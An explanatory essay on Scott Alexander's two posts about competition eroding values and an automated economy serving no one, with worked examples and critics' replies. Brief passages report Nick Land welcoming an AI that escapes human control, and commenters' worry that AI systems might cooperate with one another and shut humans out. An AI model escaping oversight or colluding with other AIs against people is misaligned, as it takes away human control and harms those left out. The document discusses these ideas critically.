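# Scott Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" and "Ascended Economy?": competition, lost values and an economy without people

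## What are the two essays, and where did their ideas come from?

Scott Alexander is an American psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex from 2013 to 2020 and now writes its successor, Astral Codex Ten. Two of his Slate Star Codex posts, published almost two years apart, deal with what competition does to the things people care about and, in the end, to people themselves.

Alexander (2014) posted *Meditations on Moloch* on 30 July 2014. He argued that unchecked competition strips away every value that does not help a competitor win, and that this can happen even if nobody wants it. When one competitor gives up something good for an advantage, the others must do the same or lose. Once they all have, they stand in roughly the same order as before, but without the thing they gave up. Alexander uses the name *Moloch* for competitive pressure that produces results nobody wants.

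*Ascended Economy?* followed on 30 May 2016. In it, Alexander imagined firms replacing their workers with robots, their managers with algorithms and their investors with automated funds, because each change is profitable. The result is an *ascended economy*, in which automated firms, funds and banks trade only with one another. It could keep building mines, railways and factories for centuries without serving any human purpose.

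Several terms recur in both essays. In a *multipolar trap*, each of many competitors gains by sacrificing something they all value, so all end up worse off. In an arms race, for example, each country spends money on weapons because its neighbours do, and none is safer as a result. *Coordination* means any arrangement, such as a law, treaty or norm, that lets competitors bind themselves to a result they all prefer. A *superintelligence* is a mind, most likely a machine, that far outperforms the best humans at almost every intellectual task. *Alignment* is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want. Alexander calls it by its older name, the Friendly AI problem.

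### Ginsberg, Bostrom and Land

One version of the 2014 essay opens with what Alexander had been reading that month: *Superintelligence* by Nick Bostrom, "Moloch" by Allen Ginsberg and *On Gnon* by Nick Land. He wrote that the three had nothing to do with each other but began to look like blind men's reports of one elephant, and he proposed to "throw the elephant right at you at ninety miles an hour". The version in general circulation omits this introduction and starts with the poem, but it still includes all three sources.

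"Moloch" is the second part of Ginsberg's *Howl*, published in 1956. In the Hebrew Bible, Moloch is a god to whom parents sacrifice their children. Ginsberg turns him into a modern city, with running money for blood and ten armies for fingers. He asks what sphinx of cement and aluminum ate up people's brains and imagination, and answers that it was Moloch. Many commentators take Moloch to be capitalism. Alexander agrees that capitalism is a big part of it, but finds that it doesn't quite fit lines such as the one that says Moloch's fate is "a cloud of sexless hydrogen". He takes the poem to be about the more general puzzle of who keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it.

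To sharpen the puzzle, Alexander borrows a scene from *Principia Discordia*, the scripture of a joke religion. A man complains to the Goddess that people everywhere hurt and plunder one another. She asks what the matter is with that, if it's what they want to do. He protests that nobody wants it and everybody hates it. She replies, "Oh. Well, then stop." The reply is funny because no single person can follow it. Alexander doesn't believe in a demon, but he thinks picturing the system as a person makes it obvious how unlike a person it is, because nobody is in charge and so there is nobody to ask to stop.

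Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote his book about the future of AI and related technologies and the risks they may pose to human civilization, according to *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review in the journal *Futures*. He gives much of his attention to a *singleton*, a single power with no rival, but he also considers a "multipolar" future. Alexander wrote about the multipolar future in *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* (2014), published on 13 July, seventeen days before the Moloch essay.

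In this future, billions or trillions of digital minds, each roughly comparable to a human one, are in Malthusian competition, meaning that their numbers grow until each has only just enough to survive. These minds can also edit themselves and each other. Alexander thought it close to inevitable that minds that edit out love, family, art and hobbies would displace minds that keep them, because these things take time and earn little. Bostrom worried that competition could also remove consciousness, if unconscious workers are as productive as conscious ones or slightly more so. That would leave "a society of economic miracles and technological awesomeness, with nobody there to benefit", which Bostrom calls a Disneyland with no children.

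The scenario Alexander took from Bostrom rests on an open question, because nobody knows whether a mind could do the same work without being conscious. Bostrom put it forward only as an extreme case. Alexander labelled the second half of *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* "total crackpottery" and said in passing that he found singleton scenarios more likely. Still, the post already contains much of what came later. In it he imagines agents that compete for shares of some universal currency, perhaps one based on mass and energy. Occasionally an agent accepts less of the currency on principle and goes extinct. Alexander included that economy in the Moloch essay by the end of the month.

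Land is the source Alexander argues with. He is a British philosopher who has long lived in China and became a leading writer of neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement that grew up on blogs. *Gnon* is his reversed acronym for "Nature or Nature's God". Because of the "or", a believer and an atheist can both accept that reality rewards some ways of living and destroys others, and they needn't settle who made the rules.

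Land put the underlying doctrine most bluntly in a post called *Hell-Baked*. He argues that Darwinian selection has no limits that matter to us, because no part of being human stands outside it. In his view, everything complex or well adapted exists because selection killed off the alternatives over enormous stretches of time, so that "everything of value has been built in Hell". He concludes that any relief from selection undoes its work, and that a gene pool or culture spared from it degenerates. This second step is much weaker than the first, because the fact that selection built something valuable doesn't show that only selection can maintain it. Selection did produce the human brain, but people now design watches and vaccines by thinking, which finds things that work far more quickly and doesn't require killing anyone.

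As Alexander reads him, Land wants societies to conform to Gnon. On this view, a society that supports people who could not survive on their own ignores cause and effect, and declines as a result. Alexander largely accepts this description of nature but rejects the advice. He argues that conforming gives a society no lasting protection, because the process that favours it today will destroy it just as readily later. Success in that process also does not make a practice good. Some wasps, for example, evolved to paralyse caterpillars and leave their young to eat them alive.

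Land's other contribution is the idea that capital could come to act for itself. In a post called *Monkey Business*, he answers a fellow neoreactionary, Michael Anissimov, who wanted the economy to serve something beyond itself. Land replies that the modern world does the opposite, through what he calls means-ends reversal. People first build tools and accumulate resources to get something else, and then accumulation becomes the goal that directs everything. Land leaves the mechanism rather abstract, but one possibility is that firms that reinvest their profits outgrow firms whose owners spend them. He does not regret this reversal, and elsewhere he calls the organization of society to meet human needs "a degraded perversion".

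Land applies the same view to AI. Most theorists treat self-preservation, efficiency and acquiring resources as means, useful to a machine whatever its final goal. Land holds that they are the only real goals, and that every other value is an exaggerated form of one of them. On this view, an AI that escapes human control is acting as intelligence naturally does, and he welcomes the prospect.

Alexander thinks Land got almost everything right but missed the *orthogonality thesis*, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If the thesis is right, a brilliant machine may want nothing except paperclips, so its brilliance is no reason to welcome it. Even if Land is right about where values come from, that doesn't help his case much. If love began as a way of getting children raised, people who learn this have no reason to care less about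 their children, and certainly no reason to hand the world over to whatever accumulates fastest.

### Hanson's economy of copies

The 2016 post grew out of a book review. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had just published *The Age of Em*, a detailed forecast of a society that runs on copied minds. *Book Review* (Alexander, 2016) discussed it at length on 28 May. Alexander already knew Hanson's ideas. Two years earlier, he had named a contest between self-copying emulated humans as one of two ways the Moloch process could end, the other being a superintelligence with a worthless goal.

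Hanson assumes that AI is very hard to build from scratch, but that within about a century engineers will be able to scan a human brain in fine detail and simulate it on a computer. The result is an *em*, a software copy of a person that can think, talk and work. Ems need no food, can run faster or slower than a biological brain, and can copy themselves like any other file.

Ems change the economy because they can be copied. In Alexander's example, Google has a thousand openings for programmers, so it finds one who is very smart and very hard-working and makes a thousand copies. As long as a copy earns more than its hardware costs to rent, running another is profitable, and each additional copy lowers the wage slightly. Copying continues until the wage only just covers the hardware, which is subsistence for an em. This poverty is strange because virtual luxuries cost almost nothing, but ems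 may have no time to enjoy them.

Some of the resulting labour practices are stranger still. A surgeon em gets one good night's sleep, and its employer saves a copy. The em operates until it tires, then the employer deletes it and starts the rested copy, repeating this forever without giving it another night off. Ems retire by running more slowly. Suppose a year of computing at full speed costs $100 and an em has saved $10. At a thousandth of full speed, a year costs ten cents, which is the annual interest on $10 at 1 percent. The em can then live on its savings indefinitely, experiencing about one week every twenty years.

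The economy grows far faster, because a shortage of skilled workers no longer holds it back. Today's economy doubles about every fifteen years. Hanson notes that machine shops and factories can already reproduce their own stock of machines in one to three months, and he thinks an em economy might double every year, month, week or even day. Ordinary humans are too slow to do any useful work, but they get rich anyway because the savings they start with grow with the economy. Hanson hopes that the ems will leave humans their property, since rich ems would worry that they might lose theirs next. The era lasts a year or two by the calendar, but the ems experience it as thousands of years.

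People drop out of Hanson's economy as workers but stay in it as owners and customers, and most of the work is still done by ems, minds that started out human. Hanson doesn't regard this as a dystopia, because ems are never hungry, rarely unemployed, and mostly copied from people who like working hard. Alexander was not reassured, since the dystopia in *Brave New World* has full employment too. He also doubted that ems would stay human for long once employers could adjust them. A simulated stimulant would stop a worker's mind from wandering, and an employer with access to the worker's reward centre could make the assigned task the only thing it wanted to do. He saw almost no interesting difference between a world of ems like that and an economy with nobody in it.

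Alexander wrote that Hanson looks at the participants in the economy and finds them recognizable, whereas Land looks at the economy as a whole and describes it as acquiring something like agency, with growth as its overriding purpose. He warned that this reading of Land might be wrong. He placed both views on one spectrum, with present-day humans at one end, then ems with leisure, then ems without it a little further along, and what he called "Nick Land's Ascended Economy" at the far end. He used a short story about a battery company that automates itself step by step to show how a real economy might move along this spectrum.

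The same review explains why Alexander later dropped the ems from his argument. Hanson had informally asked experienced AI researchers how far their fields had come towards human level in twenty years. They answered 5 to 10 percent of the way, and he extrapolated that human-level AI was centuries away. Alexander objected that Hanson had set aside large surveys of researchers that pointed to less than fifty years, while accepting a few futurists' optimism about brain scanning. He added that engineers seldom succeed by copying biology, and gave the example of the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, which did not flap its wings. A decade later, his view that AI would come before ems looks more likely to be right, since capable AI systems exist and emulated people do not.

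### The post and its caveats

Alexander thought readers were right to question the ascended economy, and he published *Ascended Economy?* two days after the review to expand on it. He reprints the battery story there "slightly edited for clarity", but one of the edits changes the scenario. In the review, he begins the last stage by saying that no humans are left, because keeping them isn't efficient. He drops that sentence from the post, so people may well still be around in the later version, holding shares or simply not mattering. This makes the scenario easier to believe but harder to judge, because the judgment now depends on what their shares are worth to them.

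Alexander hedges the post heavily. He opens by saying that "obviously speculative futurism is obviously speculative", and adds that complex futurism may be impossible. He calls the argument "inspired by" Land because giving him full credit might attribute a misreading to him, while giving him none would be unfair. Right after the battery story, Alexander says he probably went too far.

Alexander's largest caveat, near the end, is that he doesn't expect any of this to happen. He thinks superintelligence is probably so unstable that it would "explode while still in the lab", well before anyone could build an economy around it. He does think the world would end up with something like the ascended economy if Hanson's assumptions held that AI is hard, that no intelligence explosion is near and that the economy grows fast, but human-like ems didn't do much of the work.

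## How does competition destroy values, according to "Meditations on Moloch"?

"Meditations on Moloch" starts with contests that reward one thing, which Alexander calls X. For a company X might be profit, and for a politician it might be votes. At some point a competitor finds a way to get more X by giving up something else, such as decent wages or honest speech. The others have to do the same or disappear. Once they do the same, the first competitor loses its advantage, and then somebody finds the next thing to give up. Alexander thinks that in a sufficiently intense contest this continues until competitors have nothing left to give up for more X.

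Alexander argues that the solution to each case is easy from what he calls a god's-eye view, since everyone would be better off if they all stopped at once. Nobody within the system can bring this about, because whoever stops first ends up worse off. As an extreme example, he imagines a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anyone who breaks a rule, criticises one or fails to enforce one. Even if every citizen hates this system, including the leaders, it survives as long as each expects the others to obey.

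### A lake with a thousand fish farms

The clearest example comes from an older piece by Alexander criticising libertarianism. A lake holds 1,000 fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month. Waste from each farm lowers every farm's monthly profit by $1, so when all of them pollute, none earns anything. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700 a month.

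If *n* farms have no filter, each farm with a filter earns 700 − *n* dollars a month, and each farm without one earns 1,000 − *n*.

| Farms without a filter | Each farm with a filter earns | Each farm without one earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 300 | $400 | $700 |
| 999 | −$299 | $1 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

When a farm disconnects its filter, *n* rises by one, so its profit goes from 700 − *n* to 999 − *n*. It gains $299 whatever the others do. The other 999 farms lose $1 each, so the farms' combined profit falls by $700 a month. Once more than 300 farms have disconnected, even the polluters earn less than they did when everyone had a filter, but none of them can earn more by reconnecting. A voluntary pact doesn't help much, because each farmer would prefer that the others sign it while he stays out.

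The lake is a harder problem than the country with the electric shocks. Citizens there would gladly stop shocking themselves if they expected everyone else to stop, so changing their expectations is enough. But a fish farmer who is certain that all his neighbours will filter still gains $299 by disconnecting his own filter, so somebody has to change that incentive.

### Rats, sweatshops and scientific journals

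In Alexander's next case, competition destroys values without anyone calculating. A few rats land on an island full of food and spend their lives lounging about and making art. They breed until there are ten thousand, the most the island can feed, and from then on some of each generation must die. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that revives it goes extinct. A sect that limits itself to two young per couple also disappears, because its neighbours outbreed it. So does a sect that rations the island's dwindling nuts, because its neighbours eat the nuts it leaves.

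The sweatshop owner in "Meditations on Moloch" understands his situation. He would like to pay his workers more, and many of his rivals may feel the same, but higher wages mean higher prices, and customers go to whoever is cheaper. Unless he has a guarantee that nobody will undercut him, he can pay badly or go bankrupt. Alexander's point is that the industry ends up with firms that pay badly even if their owners aren't greedy.

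Alexander counts ten cases like these, in which competition, if it went far enough, could remove everything else that people value. In four more, some outside force, usually social stigma, keeps competition from going that far, and the result is only waste. Science is one of the four. Better statistical methods would make everyone's results more reliable, but a researcher who adopts them alone gets fewer striking findings, and a journal that starts printing negative results looks dull beside its rivals. The US Congress is another, because each representative does well by serving one district at the expense of the country. He cites polls in which 9 percent of Americans approved of Congress, while 62 percent of those who could name their own representative approved of that person.

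Alexander extends this to institutions in general. He thinks anyone who knows a society's incentives can predict what it will build, just as anyone who knows the terrain can predict a river's course. He had this thought while looking down from a tall building at Las Vegas, a city he believed no philosophy on Earth would endorse. The city has an indoor replica of ancient Rome because a quirk in how brains respond to gambling, together with uneven regulation, made it profitable, not because anyone decided the city should have one.

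The blogger José Luis Ricón points out in *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* (2015) that some of Alexander's examples involve no sacrificed value. One is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each gain by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. Ricón attributes Las Vegas mostly to human biology. He also argues that the same incentives can produce different behaviour in different places, so importing Finland's incentives would not turn Liberia into a Nordic paradise. He is right that the list mixes bad incentives with ignorance and bad luck, which makes competition look responsible for more than it is. But the examples of the lake, the rats and the sweatshop don't depend on the weaker ones.

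### Four restraints

Alexander names four restraints on competition to explain why people still have art, weekends and friendships. He argues that technology weakens all of them.

Spare resources are one thing that can keep competition from destroying values. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it have more food than they could want, until others arrive and multiply. Alexander thinks people now live in a similar period, which Hanson calls the dream time. While it lasts, a society can spend time on music and philosophy without losing everything to one that doesn't. Humans are slow to use up the surplus by multiplying, because a pregnancy takes nine months and a child needs about eighteen years of care. Minds that run on computers could copy themselves until they fill all the available hardware.

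Physical limits also restrain competition. A slaveholder who doesn't let his slaves eat or sleep gets less work out of them, so cruelty eventually becomes unprofitable. Alexander cites the historian John Moes, who argued that ancient slaveholders often paid wages and sold slaves their freedom because this was profitable, and that the harsher slavery of the American South was probably inefficient. Ricón replies that American slavery was efficient according to the economic historian Robert Fogel, and that most of the literature seems to agree. If so, competition can become crueller than Alexander supposed before it reaches this limit, which strengthens his argument. Technology also weakens the limit. Stimulants reduce the need for sleep, tracking devices prevent escape, and robots need neither rest nor guarding.

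Competitors also have to please people. An Ethiopian coffee plantation struggling to survive still has to grow coffee that Americans will buy and offer jobs that Ethiopians will take. Politicians likewise have to please voters. Alexander considers this one of civilization's greatest advances, but a fragile one, because a firm only has to satisfy the wishes that affect its profit. If a pesticide raises the yield and makes customers sick without their knowing why, the plantation has a reason to use it. If a machine picks coffee more cheaply than people do, the plantation no longer has a reason to care what the pickers want, and people without wages can't buy much, so firms have little reason to please them as customers either. Better persuasion techniques also let politicians win voters over without serving them.

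The last restraint, coordination, is the only one Alexander calls a good reason for hope. It needs an agreement and some way to enforce it. States use laws and police, and students do the same on a smaller scale when they shun cheats. But the people who run these institutions also compete for office, money and status. A king with no rivals could ignore such pressures, and Alexander takes this argument for monarchy seriously, but he adds that "then you risk Stalin". Real kings also depend on generals and tax collectors who might prefer another king. Technology helps people to organise, but it also gives them markets that no authority can trace or shut down. A superintelligence would have more power than everyone else combined, so nobody could hold it to an agreement.

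Alexander shows convincingly that technology can remove each restraint, but he does much less to show that on balance it will. As Ricón notes, industrial growth ended the Malthusian trap without anyone planning it, and fertility in advanced economies has since fallen below two children per woman. So far, technology has left people with more spare resources. Alexander's prediction therefore depends on machines that can copy themselves and replace workers, and the history of earlier technology offers little support for it.

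### The gardener

Alexander argues that coordination within a single society would not be enough. He is responding to Warg Franklin, another neoreactionary writer, who blamed capitalism, war, evolution and the spread of ideas for the same destruction of values. Franklin hoped that a strictly governed society could protect itself from these forces, even if it was only a small walled garden. Alexander admires Franklin's diagnosis but thinks foreign armies, diseases, ideas and cheap goods would all threaten such a society. It would have to lose, lower its own standards or spend more and more on defence. Like Land's conformity to nature, walling the society off would only delay the loss of its values.

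He concludes that a garden is secure only when nothing outside competes with it. His solution is "a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values". No human government could do this job, but he thought a superintelligence might. If machines can design smarter machines, and each round goes faster than the last, the first to start could get far enough ahead to suppress every rival permanently. People could then keep art and love even if these didn't help anyone compete. Alexander calls this hoped-for power Elua, after a god of flowers and free love in a series of fantasy novels.

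The plan needs one machine to win by a wide margin, and Alexander says people would be doomed if several became superintelligent together. The winner must also have the right values. Alexander knew this was a risk, since a superintelligence with a worthless goal is one of the two disasters he is trying to avoid. Building the gardener makes sense only if every smaller remedy fails, and most of his critics deny that they all do.

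### Could the farmers sign a contract?

Ricón thinks Alexander arrived at the gardener because he began with people who are too selfish and markets that are too competitive. He suggests that assuming people are 95 percent selfish instead of 100 would nearly be enough to avoid that conclusion. In the lake example, it isn't enough. Suppose a farmer minds a neighbour losing a dollar as much as losing five cents himself. Disconnecting his filter earns him $299 and costs his neighbours $999, which bothers him about as much as losing $50. He would have to care six times as much about their losses to keep the filter. Or suppose 5 percent of the farmers always filter. Then 50 farms filter and 950 don't, and each farm that filters loses $250 a month.

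Ricón's better point is that the farmers face the same choice every month, so they can agree to filter only while everyone else does. A farmer who stops filtering then gains an extra $299 at first but risks losing $700 every month afterwards. This can work well among a few people, but the threat is hard to believe among a thousand. One cheat costs each neighbour only $1 a month, and the neighbours would have to ruin the lake for themselves to punish him, so they need a penalty that falls on him alone.

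Ricón's main proposal provides this. The farmers write a contract that takes effect only when all thousand have signed, and a court then fines anyone who disconnects. Nobody can gain by refusing to sign while the others do, because a single refusal leaves everyone at $0. Once the contract takes effect, a farmer who disconnects loses money if the fine is more than $299 a month.

Requiring unanimity gives every farmer a veto. The last to sign could demand almost $700 a month from each of the other 999, or nearly $700,000 in all. Ricón sees this problem and leaves it to the court to decide whether anyone had a right to pollute in the first place. The farmers could instead let the contract take effect with fewer signatures. If *k* farms filter, each of them earns *k* − 300 dollars, so any group of more than 300 earns more than it would if nobody filtered. But each farm outside the group earns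 *k* dollars, so every farmer would rather stay out.

Alexander could accept the contract, since an agreement that a court can enforce is coordination in his sense. Ricón disagrees with him mainly about who should supply that coordination. He prefers many small institutions, with property rights and some altruism, to one great power, and he sees no need for an AI mastermind. This is persuasive for a lake, where a court can enforce the contract, but rival states have no court above them that can reliably enforce a judgment. Even so, they fight less than pure selfishness would predict. Ricón observes that neither Canada nor Mexico could stop an American invasion, but the United States doesn't invade. He leaves ems and a badly designed superintelligence as unsolved problems.

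### How close does competition come to its limit?

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), finds that hardly any of Alexander's examples end as badly as his argument predicts. Growers don't keep poisoning the coffee, most military budgets take a reasonable share of the economy, and local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike. The research that Ricón cites mostly supports this view, finding no race to the bottom in air pollution or environmental certification, but some sign of one in labour protection.

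Mowshowitz accepts the theory behind the examples. In his next post, *Perfect Competition*, he describes a market with many sellers of identical goods, free entry and exit, and full information. Price then falls to the cost of production, and a seller who spends money on anything else goes out of business. Buyers benefit from the low prices, so plenty of value can survive. It disappears only if the buyers have to earn their living in similar markets and have nothing left to spend. In practice the conditions never all hold. A society that pushes its members too hard also stops raising enough children and repairing what it depends on, until a shock destroys it and people start again.

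Alexander never claimed that the limit had arrived, and his four restraints explain the same encouraging facts. He and Mowshowitz disagree about how long those facts will last. Alexander sees a lucky interval, while Mowshowitz replies that consistently good luck isn't luck. Mowshowitz has strong evidence: people had much that they valued even before they escaped the Malthusian trap, whereas Alexander's rats would have given all of it up. Spare resources therefore can't be the whole explanation, and physical limits and coordination must have done more than the phrase "dream time" suggests.

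But Mowshowitz thinks these defences won't hold against very powerful AI. He also expects an advanced world that changes little to be more dangerous, because it might no longer suffer the shocks that break up bad systems. He and Ricón both make a good case that the present is safer than Alexander made it sound, but neither claims to have dealt with the future that worried Alexander most.

### Did competition create love in the first place?

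Beren Millidge, in his *Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), goes further and disputes that competition works against values. Humans evolved friendship, curiosity and play under Malthusian competition. He argues that this happened because a group whose members help one another beats individuals who don't. Affection holds such a group together, and anger makes its members punish cheats. He also argues that competition doesn't make everything alike. When one species of plankton does very well, others gain by specialising against it, so no single species takes over the ocean.

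According to Millidge, this works only if the competitors have roughly equal power, gain from working together, communicate well, and remember long enough to give cheats a bad reputation. They must also be unable to calculate, case by case, exactly when betrayal would benefit them. Humans can't do this, so they rely on rules such as not stealing, and they come to value the rules for their own sake.

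A very capable AI might not need the rules. One reader of the transcript objected that cooperating for the benefits isn't friendship, and that a strategic mind would stop cooperating as soon as the benefits ended. Others pointed out that AI systems could cooperate well with one another and leave humans out, much as humans have done with other animals. Millidge has shown that competition can produce things people love, which Alexander's example of the rats would not suggest. But the conditions Millidge gives offer little reason to expect this between humans and much more powerful machines, and he says he has no good answers about what people should do in a world of many AIs.

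Alexander later moved some way in this direction. In *Studies On Slack* (2020), he argued that evolution works best between total competition, which he still called Moloch, and no competition, which he called slack, using Mowshowitz's term. Without competition, a few animals might happen to develop eyes, but eyes would never spread. Yet weaker selection for fitness can eventually produce a fitter animal. On this view, competition is useful in the right amount, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a gardener who abolishes it.

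### Rivals who don't want a deal

In his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he thinks Alexander didn't properly separate two problems. Everyone on the lake prefers a world with filters, so a deal could make them all better off. No such deal exists with what Carlsmith calls a locust, a rival that wants only to grow and consume resources. In his example, a race to settle the universe, a machine that wants paperclips would agree to slow down because it needs material to make them from. A locust would refuse, because it would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster.

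According to Carlsmith, good values often don't put an agent at a disadvantage, because a good agent can use the same methods as its rivals and use what it gains for different ends. But it does have a disadvantage, which better bargaining can't remove, when the winning method is something it objects to, such as lying or causing suffering, or when it has to protect frail humans and its rivals don't.

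The gardener could help the fish farmers and the sweatshop owners by enforcing an agreement that they would all welcome. Controlling locusts would take much harsher measures, such as limits on reproduction, space settlement, new technology and the kinds of mind that anyone may create. Carlsmith finds this frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. The gardener might be totalitarian or incompetent, and might end growth and discovery. Carlsmith also allows that a world of locusts might contain something of value, since they would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and might be conscious. He still concludes that the best futures would require considerable control over competition.

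When an audience member proposed banning locusts and leaving everyone else free, Carlsmith agreed that this would help if few other kinds of values had the same advantage. This ban is far more modest than Alexander's plan, because the enforcer wouldn't need to know everything that humans value. But the enforcer would still have to be strong enough to stop any locust that somebody built in secret.

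## How could an economy come to run without people, according to "Ascended Economy?"?

The coffee plantation in "Meditations on Moloch" has to satisfy its pickers and customers because it can't make money without them. In "Ascended Economy?", Alexander imagines a firm that makes batteries for electric cars and gradually stops needing people for anything. At first, everyone involved wants something other than batteries. The inventor hopes to improve the human race, the workers support families, the chief executive wants a very big yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A suburban mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice.

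The company then replaces its inventor with a genetic algorithm, a program that varies a design many times and keeps the best versions. Robots replace the workers, and a superintelligent program replaces the chief executive. Each change raises profit, so shareholders who care only about returns have reason to approve. Next, a venture capital fund run by an algorithm owns the company, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other firms. Once every firm is automated, automated banks lend to automated companies, which dig mines and build factories to make robots for one another. Alexander compares the result to a strategy game in which players mine resources to build weapons to conquer territory with more resources.

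The early stages are the easiest to believe, since many industries had already replaced workers with robots by 2016. As an example of how management could be automated, Alexander pointed to the DAO, a leaderless investment fund whose members voted on its investments. It ran on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network that can also run programs. He thought a programmer might one day combine such a fund with a successful investing program, so that savers could send it money and get more back without any human in between. It could return more to savers than a hedge fund even if it chose investments no better, because no managers would take a cut. Alexander calls a firm with robot workers and robot owners an *ascended corporation*.

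Human customers are harder to remove from the economy than workers, because a company saves money by dismissing a worker but not by losing a customer. Alexander had argued in his review of Hanson's book that most consumers are already companies, governments and organisations, and that a business can sell to a trucking firm just as well as to a driver. But for human customers to stop mattering, they would have to run out of money or become a tiny part of a much larger market, and nothing in the battery story would cause either.

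### Why firms should still serve people

Alexander raises a similar objection. People existed before firms did, so the first firms had to sell to people. Later firms sold to those firms, so every firm should serve people, either directly or through other firms. A very rich person could pay to set up firms that only supply one another, but would have no reason to. Similarly, somebody had to invest in the first firm, so even if that firm invests in others, which invest in still others, the profits should eventually reach a human being. Alexander calls humans "the stockholders of last resort", but then asks whether this is right.

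The argument about customers is better at explaining how firms begin than how they continue. The battery company starts by serving drivers and ends up supplying trucks, without anyone founding a new firm. The argument about owners is stronger, because a share remains a claim on profits no matter how many funds stand between the firm and the person.

Alexander thinks the link to people could still break by accident. If a hundred layers of firms separate a mine from any human buyer, and each wants something slightly different from what the next wants, the differences could add up. Suppose, for illustration, that 99 percent of each layer's work is useful to the next. After a hundred layers, only 37 percent of the original effort benefits people. At 95 percent per layer, less than 1 percent does. Markets correct some of these errors because a firm that makes the wrong thing loses its customer,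 but when that customer is another firm, this only keeps the supplier useful to that firm.

Alexander gives the example of a plan to spend millions of dollars on floating platforms halfway between New York and London, where traders could exploit the time that light takes to cross the Atlantic. The owners would presumably profit, but he isn't sure whose needs the platforms would serve. He also doesn't know how much of an economy could consist of such projects.

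People might also create non-human buyers on purpose. Alexander imagines a philanthropist who sets up an automated charity to fund mathematical research, so that 0.1 percent of the demand behind the economy comes from a fixed preference for mathematics. He isn't worried, because the charity has only as much power as it has money. But its share might grow. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect foundations that spend slowly to own more and more of a fully automated economy. American law makes foundations spend at least 5 percent of their assets a year, but returns in such an economy would probably be many times higher than that.

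### The steel-and-robots loop

Alexander's other possible accident is a *closed loop*, a set of firms that buy everything they need from one another. In his example, one company uses steel to make mining robots, and another uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts either money or the other's product, and the two could keep expanding until they filled the universe with steel and robots, whether or not anybody wanted them. Alexander says he doesn't understand the real economy well enough to know if a fully self-sustaining loop could arise by chance, but he guesses that one would be enough.

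Alexander's real-life example is a pair of pricing algorithms that raised the price of a book on fly genetics to more than $20 million. It's a weak precedent for an economy without people, because the algorithms only had to change a number, whereas a steel company has to find ore, energy and spare parts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and mines 12 tonnes before it wears out. If the robot company sells each robot to the mining company for 11 tonnes, both companies gain a tonne per robot. If they turn all the steel into new robots, 100 robots become 120, so their number grows by 20 percent a cycle. In a second loop that is identical except that people take 5 percent of the steel for their own use, each robot leaves 11.4 tonnes for building, and growth is 14 percent a cycle.

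| Cycles completed | Robots in the loop that pays people nothing | Robots in the loop that pays 5 percent | Steel people receive in the next cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 60 tonnes |
| 10 | 619 | 371 | 222 tonnes |
| 50 | about 910,000 | about 70,000 | about 42,000 tonnes |

After 50 cycles, the loop that pays people nothing is about 13 times as large as the loop that pays them. The paying loop has still grown about 700-fold, and so has people's income from it. But its share of all the robots has fallen from half to about 7 percent, so people have become much richer while losing most of their influence over what the economy makes. If both loops needed the same limited ore, the larger could outbid the smaller, and people's income might then fall too.

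At the same growth rates, if the mathematics charity spent nothing while everyone else withdrew 5 percent each cycle, its share of all wealth would grow from 0.1 percent to half in about 135 cycles.

But the arithmetic doesn't explain why any owner would accept no payout. If people own the faster loop, they can ask for some of the steel whenever they like.

### Would production stop without human customers?

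Graeme, the first reader to comment on *Ascended Economy?*, could imagine robot managers and robot investors but not an economy without outputs. He thought that even if AI made almost everyone obsolete, a few million extremely rich people would still be consumers.

This dispute is more than a century old. In the early 1900s the economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky argued that production creates its own market, so demand for goods can grow while human consumption falls. In his extreme case, machines have replaced every worker except one, and the capitalists limit their own consumption to accumulate capital. Coal and iron then go into producing more coal and iron until the minerals run out.

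His fellow Marx scholars were scornful. In *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), Luxemburg replied that his whole proof was Marx's diagram of a growing economy with different figures, which could be continued for as long as the ink and paper lasted. In *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* (1925), Bukharin wrote that if coal and iron served only to make coal and iron, the last worker might as well spit at the ceiling all day. Luxemburg's objection also applies to the steel and robots, because the sums can be consistent even if nobody has a motive to keep producing. Bukharin's is less damaging. He shows that such production would be useless to people, which Alexander also believes, but not that it would stop.

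The modern version of the objection is that AI will cause a slump. Fortune (2026) described a scenario from the research firm Citrini in which AI creates "ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. Companies lay off office workers, who then spend less, so companies cut costs by using even more AI. Machines don't replace the lost spending because they buy no discretionary goods.

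In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas explains the idea with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When machines take over all the fishing and harvesting, the workers have no wages to spend. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

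Imas then gives a numerical example of a larger economy, in which workers spend 90 percent of any extra income and owners 20 percent. Automation cuts labour's share of income from 60 percent to 5, while lower prices raise basic consumption only slightly. Output falls by nearly 48 percent, even though the economy could produce far more than before. When Imas adds investment, which this first version leaves out, it has to exceed half of output to prevent a fall, compared with 15 percent before.

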